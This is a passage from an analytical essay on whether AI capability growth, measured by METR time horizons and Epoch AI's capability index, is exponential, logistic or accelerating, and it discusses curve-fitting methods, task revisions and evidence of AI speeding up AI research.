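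The rental price of AI chips has also stopped falling. It rose in 2026 while the price of tokens fell, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). The average price that customers paid dropped from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to less than $1 in October, according to an index from the data company Silicon Data reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). The average fell because OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices and many businesses switched to cheaper open-weight models. AI agents also lowered it, because they reread much of the same text during a long task, and providers charge less for text they have already stored.

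Phillips infers that AI companies are moving further from profitability. This doesn't follow from chip rents and token prices alone, because profit margins also depend on how many tokens a chip can produce in an hour. If better software tripled that number in a year, rents could rise by 50% and token prices fall by half without reducing the margin.

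## Which curve fits the record of AI time horizons?

METR's time horizons doubled about 14 times in seven years, from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in February 2019, to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The record is long enough to rule out some growth curves, but METR changed its tasks along the way, and the newest horizons are the least certain.

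### How METR built the series

Kwa and colleagues fitted their line to 12 frontier models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. Horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at an 80% success rate doubled every 204 days. The line explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

At first, the researchers tested only nine models, all from 2023 and 2024, on the longer tasks. Horizons doubled about every six months, but only two of the models dated from 2023, and with the 2024 models alone the doubling time was three months. To extend the record back to older models, the researchers wrote 66 very short tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. Even GPT-2 could sometimes do them. The older models' horizons roughly matched the later trend extended backwards.

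In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added 73 tasks to the task set, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. METR then remeasured 14 models.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
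|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure uses the old measurements for the three models before GPT-4, because METR did not retest them. For models since 2023, the revision shortened the doubling time by a fifth, even though most of the models were the same. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, and both changes made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

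The revised set also soon became too easy. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

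In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That doubling time is within the interval from March, so it is not by itself evidence of further acceleration.

The November horizons can't simply extend the earlier series, because the same model can have quite different horizons on different tasks, as GPT-4 did. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would be only 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one every 7.7 months. Joining the two numbers would make progress appear to have slowed to less than half the pace METR reports.

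### A ceiling of three and a half hours

The best-known argument for a slowdown comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They took METR's 15 frontier models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, and fitted the logistic curve

h = H/(1 + e^(−k · (d − d0))),

where h is the horizon, d the release date, H the ceiling, k the initial growth rate and d0 the date of the inflection point. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing for eight months when the paper appeared. The mean squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

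Ge and colleagues measured these errors in minutes, so the newest models dominate the result. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon adds about 300 to the total squared error, while an estimate of two minutes for GPT-2's two-second horizon, which is 60 times too long, adds only 4. The exponential's total squared error over all 15 models is about 5,100, which a single miss of 71 minutes would produce.

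The logistic curve fits the early models very badly. Fitted this way, it gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second, which is thousands of times too short. This miss adds almost nothing to the total error because the error is measured in minutes.

METR measured its errors on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. This suits the data better than measuring errors in minutes, because the uncertainty in a horizon grows with the horizon. On the original tasks, the interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, roughly a factor of two either way in both cases. Giving more weight to recent models can make sense in a short-term forecast, but measuring errors in minutes gives almost no weight to models from before 2024.

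Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to minimise error in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise error in the logarithm of the time horizon. Each curve therefore has an advantage on its own scale, and comparing both in minutes favours the logistic curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge.

Later models provide a fairer test. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the curve must have been a little over 100 minutes in early June. Its ceiling is twice that, about three and a half hours.

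Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes on the same tasks. METR published that result seven weeks before the paper's date. The result alone was weak evidence, because its interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours on the revised tasks, on which most recent models have longer horizons than on the original ones. Adjusting for that difference raises the logistic ceiling to about five and a half hours, close to the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, about five times the adjusted ceiling.

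Ge and colleagues also proposed a more flexible model, in which the horizon is the product of two logistic curves. One curve represents the underlying language model and has its inflection point in November 2024. The other represents the model's training in step-by-step reasoning and has its inflection point in June 2026. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several logistic curves, with inflection points spread over time, can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off.

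This model's curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. In November, METR found that growth on checkable tasks was still exponential, according to Newsroom America. The four months after July allow for little more than one doubling, so this finding doesn't yet rule out the model. The model is also hard to refute, because a new breakthrough would add another logistic curve and postpone the ceiling. Ge and colleagues say that data alone cannot show whether such a breakthrough will come. They present their model as a plausible alternative to the exponential rather than a forecast.

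### Steady or accelerating growth

The straight line and the hyperbola that Kwa and colleagues rejected both fit poorly. A straight line can't match growth of about five minutes from 2019 to early 2023 and more than 100 minutes in the next two years. The simplest hyperbola, with r = 2, accelerates too sharply. The horizon grew about 3,300-fold in the 74 months from GPT-2 to o3, and such a hyperbola through both points would have reached infinity about 16 hours after o3's release.

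Rejecting such an extreme curve is weak evidence against milder acceleration. Under the 10% rule from *AI 2027*, r is just 1.15. Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, which can curve upward as gently as needed to match the data, but decided against fitting one because they had only 12 models. A double exponential includes the ordinary exponential as a limiting case, so it always fits past data at least as well, whether or not growth is accelerating.

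Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a super-exponential fit to these data. He thought AI systems that speed up AI research could well make the trend super-exponential, but that the existing horizons contain almost no information about when or how strongly this would happen. He recommended an exponential with wide uncertainty about its slope, which allows for faster progress without assuming that progress will keep accelerating.

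One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* largely agreed with Hilton about the data but gave the data slightly more weight. The original forecast had treated exponential and super-exponential growth as equally likely. The main reason was conceptual, as the forecasters thought that the general skills needed for long projects would make each further doubling easier. Kwa and colleagues add that the curve must become super-exponential if AI systems ever match human experts on tasks of every length, since their horizon would then be infinite. But METR counts a model's successes on each task and doesn't compare them with people's success rates. Experts fail at some very long tasks, so a system that only matched them might still have a finite horizon.

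The evidence for faster-than-exponential growth is that doubling times get shorter when the trend is measured from a later starting date. On METR's revised tasks, they fall from 197 days to 131 and then 89, whereas a steady exponential would give roughly the same figure each time. The horizon of o3 was also above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

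But doubling times for short periods are unreliable. For 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues give three months in one analysis and 143 days in another, both shorter than the 185 days in that comparison. When a period includes only a few models, one unusually good model near the end can make the line much steeper. An analyst can also try several starting dates and find one that supports almost any view. A single lasting speed-up in 2023 or 2024 would produce the same falling sequence of doubling times.

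*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits exponentials to METR's data from 2019 and from 2023, but excludes any model with a time horizon above 16 hours because of METR's warning about long horizons. This removes the newest models, which are the most likely to show that growth is accelerating.

### How much data it takes to see the difference

Suppose the horizon's growth starts to accelerate today, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The table compares this with a steady exponential that has the same first doubling time.

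| Initial doubling times elapsed | Growth of steady exponential | Growth of accelerating curve | Lead of accelerating curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8-fold | 10-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 4 | 16-fold | 29-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 5 | 32-fold | 96-fold | 3-fold |
| 6 | 64-fold | 415-fold | 6.5-fold |
| 8 | 256-fold | about 40,000-fold | 155-fold |

The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate, so a result this uncertain could not reveal even the threefold lead after five initial doubling times. The lower end equals METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5 on the revised tasks, so the interval allows for anything from no progress to a twelvefold improvement in ten weeks.

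Several models together are more informative than one, and errors that affect them all equally don't change the shape of the curve. Errors that affect only the long tasks can. METR estimated the human times for 26 of its 31 longest tasks, and if those estimates are too high, only the newest models get inflated horizons and the curve seems to accelerate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, growth would look slower than it is.

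In practice the difference is even harder to see than the table suggests, because nobody knows the initial doubling time in advance. An analyst who fits an exponential to the accelerating curve will choose a shorter doubling time, which removes most of the gap. Over a period of five initial doubling times, an exponential with a doubling time 0.76 times the initial one stays within about 22% of the accelerating curve. An exponential refitted over eight initial doubling times stays within a factor of three, even though the accelerating curve ends 155 times as high as the original exponential.

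This is why a good fit to the data used to draw a curve, known as in-sample fit, is weak evidence. Adding a parameter to a formula can only improve its fit, so statisticians penalise formulas for each one. A common method is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = n · ln(MSE) + p · ln(n),

where n is the number of models, MSE the mean squared error and p the number of fitted parameters. The formula with the lower value wins. With 12 models, one additional parameter must reduce the squared error by 19% to pay for itself.

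The time horizons METR measured typically differ from its trend line by a factor of about 1.5. If that scatter is random and models appear at regular intervals, it would take about 1,200 models, on average, for the accelerating curve to have the better BIC score when the record spans three times the initial doubling time. It would take 50 models when the record spans five times the initial doubling time, and a dozen when it spans six. METR had 17 frontier models on its original tasks and 11 on the revised ones.

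The penalty for extra parameters can't correct an unsuitable measure of error. When error is measured in minutes, the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues easily beats METR's exponential, even after the penalty for its third parameter, because its squared error is a twelfth of the exponential's.

Another method is to hold back some of the data and check how well a formula predicts them. Nguyen and Fithian did this for the earlier step of the analysis, in which METR estimates each model's horizon from its successes and failures. METR had allowed each model's success to drop at its own rate as tasks got longer. Using one rate for all models fits the original data less well because it has fewer parameters, but it predicted the held-back results better on 11 of 12 measures.

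If the 10% rule had applied ever since GPT-2, the record would already be long enough to show it. Under that rule, the horizon grows from two seconds to 12 hours in seven years if the first doubling takes almost 11 months, so nearly eight initial doubling times have passed. For March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, a steady exponential through the same two points gives a horizon of about 11 minutes, while the accelerating curve gives just under two minutes.

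METR originally measured GPT-4's time horizon as 5.4 minutes, which is proportionally closer to the exponential curve. On the revised tasks, it measured 3.5 minutes, which is closer to the accelerating curve. Remeasuring one old model is therefore enough to change which curve appears to fit better. More models from before 2023 would help distinguish the curves, but METR has only three, all measured on the old tasks.

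### Testing the curves on later models

The most convincing test of a curve is whether it predicts the time horizons of models that did not exist when someone drew it. *The Customer Is the Builder* tests the trend this way, fitting it only to models released before AI coding agents took off and comparing it with later ones. It also cautions that passing such a test does not make forecasts certain.

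One new model's result is often not enough to show which curve fits best. Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Over that gap, METR's three doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days implied horizons of about 7, 8 and 10 hours, all within the interval around Opus 4.6's measured horizon.

Early results fell below the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. A commenter pointed out that the forecast's super-exponential line reached four hours by the end of the year, almost ten times as long. At the end of the year, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon. Its 50% horizon was 5.3 hours on the revised tasks, and 80% horizons are usually at least four times shorter, so its 80% horizon would have been 80 minutes at most. The forecast rose too fast, but a super-exponential curve with a slower start could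 still have been right.

The November results allow a longer test. Frontier models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. *AI 2027* extrapolated the 80% horizon from that month, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. The 50% horizon has grown at a similar rate, so the table applies the same curve to it and compares the result after 20 months with the other curves.

| Curve | Horizon in November 2026 |
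|---|---|
| Logistic with inflection in June 2025 | at most 3.5 hours, or 5.5 on the revised tasks |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 7 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 22 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 48 hours |
| Longest horizon METR reported | 27 hours |

The logistic curve and the seven-month exponential are both far too low, so a single exponential since 2019 describes recent progress poorly, though it fitted the first six years well. The measured 27 hours lie between the other two curves, somewhat closer to the steady one. But those two curves differ only about twofold, and the change of tasks could have moved the result by as much.

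Cotra's forecasts show how easily a few months of data can lead to overcorrection. In January, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours on tasks like METR's existing ones. The horizon reported in November was 27 hours, close to the January guess, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so the March guess may still be right for the old ones.

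Under the assumptions in the table, the two remaining curves will be much easier to distinguish in June 2027, six initial doubling times after the start. By then the steady exponential would reach 64 hours and the accelerating one about 415 hours, or more than ten working weeks. To measure horizons that long, METR would need many tasks that take skilled people weeks or months, and reliable estimates of how long each one takes.

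## Did AI progress speed up once, or is it still speeding up?

METR's time horizons have doubled about every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the longer record. That difference would appear if the growth rate rose once (a broken exponential) or if it has been rising all along (a super-exponential).

Distinguishing a broken exponential from a super-exponential takes average growth rates from three periods. If a quantity grew threefold in one year and tenfold in the next, a broken exponential that has already sped up would give tenfold growth again in the third year, while a super-exponential would give more. A series of breaks, each to a higher rate, would also amount to super-exponential growth, as in Hanson's sequence of economic modes. So it matters a great deal whether progress has sped up once or twice since 2023.

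### Epoch AI's break tests

Epoch AI first looked for a bend in the trend of ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, so progress became 1.85 times as fast. Repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. METR's time horizons showed a speed-up of 40% in October 2024.

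That test compared the bend only with a single straight line, so a curve that steepened gradually might have fitted just as well. In April 2026 Epoch AI therefore compared how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, fitted four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

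The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and used it to predict scores over the following six months. Then they added the next model to the data and repeated the process.

| Measure | Curve that predicted best | Change in slope | Earlier test for a single bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | 2- to 3-fold | 1.85-fold, April 2024 |
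| METR time horizon (logarithm) | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | 2- to 3-fold | 1.4-fold, October 2024 |
| Mathematics index | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | 2- to 3-fold | – |
| WeirdML V2 index | One straight line | None | – |

On the first three measures, reasoning models also started from a higher level. This jump probably explains why the earlier test put the ECI's bend in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026, the line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the line for other models and rises by 14 points a year instead of six. The two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards, so a test that allows a bend but no jump has to put the bend too early.

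WeirdML V2 may differ from the other three measures because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for much. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers have concentrated their training on such tasks, so Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

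The comparison gives strong evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has ended. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The scores since then look more like a single speed-up than a continuing one. The ECI rose by an average of 14 points a year between September 2024 and June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a new record. If the slope had kept rising as steadily as the change from 8.3 to 15.5 implies, the average would have been about 17.

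However, the result depends on where the period ends. The record rose at 13 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, then at 18 points a year until June 2026, which looks like further acceleration. But no model in the data beat Claude Fable 5 over the next 12 weeks. If those weeks are included, the pace since October 2025 falls to between 13 and 14 points a year.

### A one-time lift from reinforcement learning

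The usual explanation for the 2024 speed-up is reinforcement learning for reasoning. A model attempts many problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Other things changed at about the same time, including how much computing power models used to answer a question, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the speed-up came from this training.

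If reinforcement learning was the main cause, we have good reason to expect the speed-up to be temporary. Suppose a developer's training budget grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning's share of it rises from 1% to 50% in the first year. The computing power for reinforcement learning then grows 200-fold. The next year it could grow at most eightfold, even if the developer spent the whole budget on it, and after that it could grow only as fast as the budget.

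*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay from early 2026, forecast on this basis that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, and return to METR's original seven-month doubling time. The gains from the fast period would remain. Two years of 3.5-month doublings would leave time horizons about ten times as long as two years of seven-month doublings. One reader thought the slowdown had already begun, because the 80% time horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3.

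The predicted slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. The forecast was for a slowdown by 2027, so it could still prove right. But if reinforcement learning already takes up most of the budget at leading companies, its boost to progress should be fading by now, and something else must be sustaining the current rate.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered another version of the explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026, arguing that the 2024 break in the ECI was a break at OpenAI, whose models then held most of the records. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. Each company's slope roughly doubled once, and the industry's record never rose at four times its original pace. Anthropic's speed-up could therefore be the same lift from reinforcement learning, a year later.

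Epoch AI's scores support the timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025. From then until June 2026 it rose by 22 points a year, or 17 if the period runs to 1 September. The cause is less clear, because Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. That fits nostalgebraist's explanation only if Anthropic scaled up reasoning training much later than it first used it.

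### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence for a different cause. METR's staff examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use over 11 weeks, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

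The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's model reports. Few benchmarks link it to the public index, so scores on the two scales are not directly comparable. To test for acceleration, Anthropic splits the scores at an earlier model, fits a line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

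METR put this ratio at 1.9 with the split in October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, as nostalgebraist argues, that would also lower the combined ratio, because the period before October 2025 would include fast progress.

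METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgment very uncertain. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translates the estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. That is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8), and it leaves a factor of about 1.15 for everything else. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

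Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the argument. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping other developers progress faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mainly to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, adds that for AI to double the overall pace, it must be speeding up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two.

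METR's judgment is still worth taking seriously. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work, and Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is an informed guess by people who saw more than they could publish. The published slope ratio alone fits equally well with AI speeding up research and with a late boost from reinforcement learning.

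### A jump from larger models

A single large jump can make a slope look steeper than it is. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, and halfway through one year a larger type of model adds a one-time gain of five points. If releases are evenly spaced, a straight line fitted to that year's scores has a slope of 22.5 points a year. Progress would appear to have become 50% faster, although the index rises at 15 points a year both before and after the jump.

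Anthropic's scores may contain such a jump. During 2026 the company introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its previous largest, Opus. Mowshowitz writes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos brought a one-off improvement and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. METR's chart also includes unreleased models, which don't fit that account. Including them raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9-fold, from about 1.7-fold in an earlier Anthropic report.

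dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, re-plotted METR's chart to see whether a jump combined with a smaller change of slope would fit. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. In another version, dprkay moved the change of slope to ten weeks after an early Mythos model became available inside Anthropic, to allow time for researchers to benefit from it. The ratio was then 1.69. Both versions matched the points well by eye, but dprkay didn't test them against METR's fit.

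A jump at Mythos is hard to reconcile with METR's statement about training compute, since larger models normally need more of it. Mythos may have been on the long-term compute trend while the Opus models released around the same time were below it. Or METR may have meant only that compute did not explain the change of slope. Anthropic has not published the figures that would settle this.

In the re-plots, the slope also depends on which models the line includes. A line for the Opus models, which leaves out Mythos and most of the smaller Sonnet models, rises by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two slopes cannot both last, because Opus would soon overtake Mythos. Opus may be catching up temporarily by learning from the outputs of the larger models.

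Dprkay concludes that Anthropic may now be progressing at twice its earlier pace, but that the pace was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. That would mean progress sped up twice rather than once, which would be evidence that it is still speeding up. The data can hardly support this distinction. The error bars are large, and one researcher quoted in METR's report favoured a cause other than AI, though Anthropic redacted what that cause was.

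### What another year of data would show

On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's index has recently been rising by about 29 points a year. If so, METR's ratio of 1.9 implies a rise of about 15 points a year before October 2025. The table shows what each explanation would mean over the next year. In the bottom row, the pace doubles again, which is just one example of continuing acceleration.

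| Explanation | Gain in Anthropic's index | Gain in the public ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary lift that fades | Back towards 15 points | Back towards 6 points |
| One lasting speed-up | About 29 points | About 14 points |
| Continuing acceleration | More than 29 points; 58 if the pace doubles again | More than 14 points; 28 if the pace doubles again |

A jump at Mythos combined with a lasting change of slope would give almost the same gain as one lasting speed-up, because the Mythos line already rises by 27 to 29 points a year. The two would differ noticeably only when Anthropic introduced a still larger family of models. If much of Anthropic's progress comes in jumps, the index should jump again at that point and then return to its previous slope.

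The first new results don't favour any of these explanations. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) points to an internal Anthropic model that scored 186.3 in December, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. At 29 points a year, that lead equals about 12 weeks of progress. A commenter calculated that it was in line with the recent trend.

Epoch AI's projection for the public index can be used to test whether the pace of progress is changing. If the trend since September 2024 continues, a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027 should score about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. If the record were exactly on the trend line that day and its pace then doubled, it would take about half a year to rise above the interval. If the pace instead returned to that of the models before reasoning models, the record would take about as long to fall below the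 interval. A single surprising release in early 2027 would therefore be weak evidence of a speedup or a slowdown.

Results from other companies could help identify the cause. If AI's contribution to research is driving the speed-up, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time as its models become more useful to its researchers. OpenAI's progress should not speed up again if reinforcement learning gives each company only a one-time boost.

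Pretraining loss is another useful measure. It shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, a month after OpenAI published its own. If the loss starts to fall faster than its earlier trend, reinforcement learning on the same models cannot be the cause.

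A slowdown would be harder to interpret if companies chose it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set common capability limits and wait to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. If they did so in 2027, the index could flatten just as the temporary-lift explanation predicts, even though faster progress was still technically possible.

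## Does the answer depend on how capability is measured?

A chess program can improve in a straight line, exponentially and along an S-curve at the same time, depending on which number we plot. Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, link the rating difference between two players, d, to the share of the points that the stronger one can expect to win:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The odds, E/(1 − E), are then 10^(d/400). Suppose a program starts at the same rating as an opponent who never improves, and gains 100 rating points a year.

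| Years | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games, but each follows a different curve. The lead grows by the same amount every year. The odds grow exponentially, doubling about every 14 months, and the expected score follows a logistic curve that levels off at 100%. The lead is a logarithmic measure of the odds, so it grows in a straight line when the odds grow exponentially.

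Capability has no natural unit, so the shape of its growth curve depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Prices and user numbers don't have this problem, because dollars and people are natural units.

On an ordinary graph, the two main measures of AI capability have followed different paths since late 2024. The ECI is close to a straight line, while the time horizon curves steeply upward. But the two are roughly the same curve on different scales. Before the break in 2024, the ECI record rose by about eight points a year and the horizon doubled about 1.7 times a year. Since then, the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year and the horizon has doubled about 3.3 times a year. In both periods, one doubling of the horizon went with four to five ECI points.

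Nguyen and Fithian found an even closer match within METR's own data. They gave each model an ability score based on which tasks it solved, much as the ECI does with benchmarks. After they adjusted the scores' zero point and unit, the scores matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The same progress therefore looks linear when plotted as ability and exponential when plotted in hours.

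### What survives a change of scale

Any scale on which better models score higher ranks the models in the same order. The time developers took to get from one model's level to another's is also the same on every such scale. If going from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's took 29 months on one scale, it took 29 months on all of them.

A sudden change of pace survives too, as long as the conversion between the scales is smooth. If B = φ(A), where φ is an increasing function, then

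dB/dt = φ′(A) · dA/dt.

A has the same value just before and just after a sharp break, so φ′(A) does too. If A starts to rise twice as fast, so does B. With gradual acceleration, φ′(A) changes as A grows, which can create or cancel acceleration in B. The evidence for a single speed-up in 2024 therefore depends less on the choice of scale than the evidence for continuing acceleration does. Even so, Epoch AI's tests found a larger speed-up on the ECI than on the logarithm of the horizon. Uncertainty could explain the difference, but the two measures may also not convert perfectly into each other.

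A singularity remains after a change of scale if the new scale has no upper limit and becomes infinite only when the old one does. The hyperbola 1/(1 − t/2) reaches infinity at year 2, and so does its natural logarithm, although the logarithm is only 9.8 an hour before then. A scale with an upper limit removes the singularity. For example, if the hyperbola gives the odds of success, A, then the success rate is A/(1 + A), which reaches 100% at year 2.

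The reverse is also possible. In Ord's example, if the error rate falls linearly to zero, the time between failures grows hyperbolically to infinity.

### Easy minutes and hard minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. This let them estimate from the data where difficulty rises quickly and where it doesn't.

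The spline is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. It also predicted held-back results better than the straight line on all 12 of the study's measures. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of these models' corrected horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

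The flat stretch can make progress appear to accelerate. If ability rises steadily, the horizon grows at a steady pace up to two minutes, much faster from two to 30 minutes, and then at its earlier pace again. An analyst whose data ended at 30 minutes might conclude that progress was super-exponential, while one whose data started there would see only steady growth.

Frontier models crossed this stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025, when horizons reached about an hour. Progress also seemed to speed up during this period, but the flat stretch probably explains little of the speed-up in METR's published figures. METR fits a straight line to each model's results on tasks of every length, so a local irregularity has little effect. As a result, the published horizons follow ability more closely than the corrected ones do. The ECI, which doesn't use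 human times, also sped up in 2024.

The same problem could return on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond about 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. If month-long projects are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, horizons will accelerate even if ability improves at a steady rate. If they are much harder, horizons will seem to stall.

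Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier METR work that found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos. Time horizons for such tasks would be a poor measure of AI capability, whatever growth curve they followed.

### Errors in the human times

METR could not obtain valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler found in a November 2026 reanalysis that errors in these estimates affect the time horizons much more than the doubling time.

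Only errors that depend on the length of the task change the slope of the trend line, and even large ones change it little. Suppose METR's times are too high for long tasks, so that a task it lists at t minutes really takes t^0.9 minutes. A 12-hour horizon would shrink to 6.2 hours, but a doubling time of 110 days would lengthen only to 122, and the trend would still be exponential. Errors could make an exponential trend look super-exponential only if they grew faster than this for the longest tasks, where METR relies most on estimates.

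Changing the tasks has had a larger effect than these timing errors. In January 2026, METR revised its task set, accepting a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" (METR, 2026). The revision cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

### Must the horizon become infinite?

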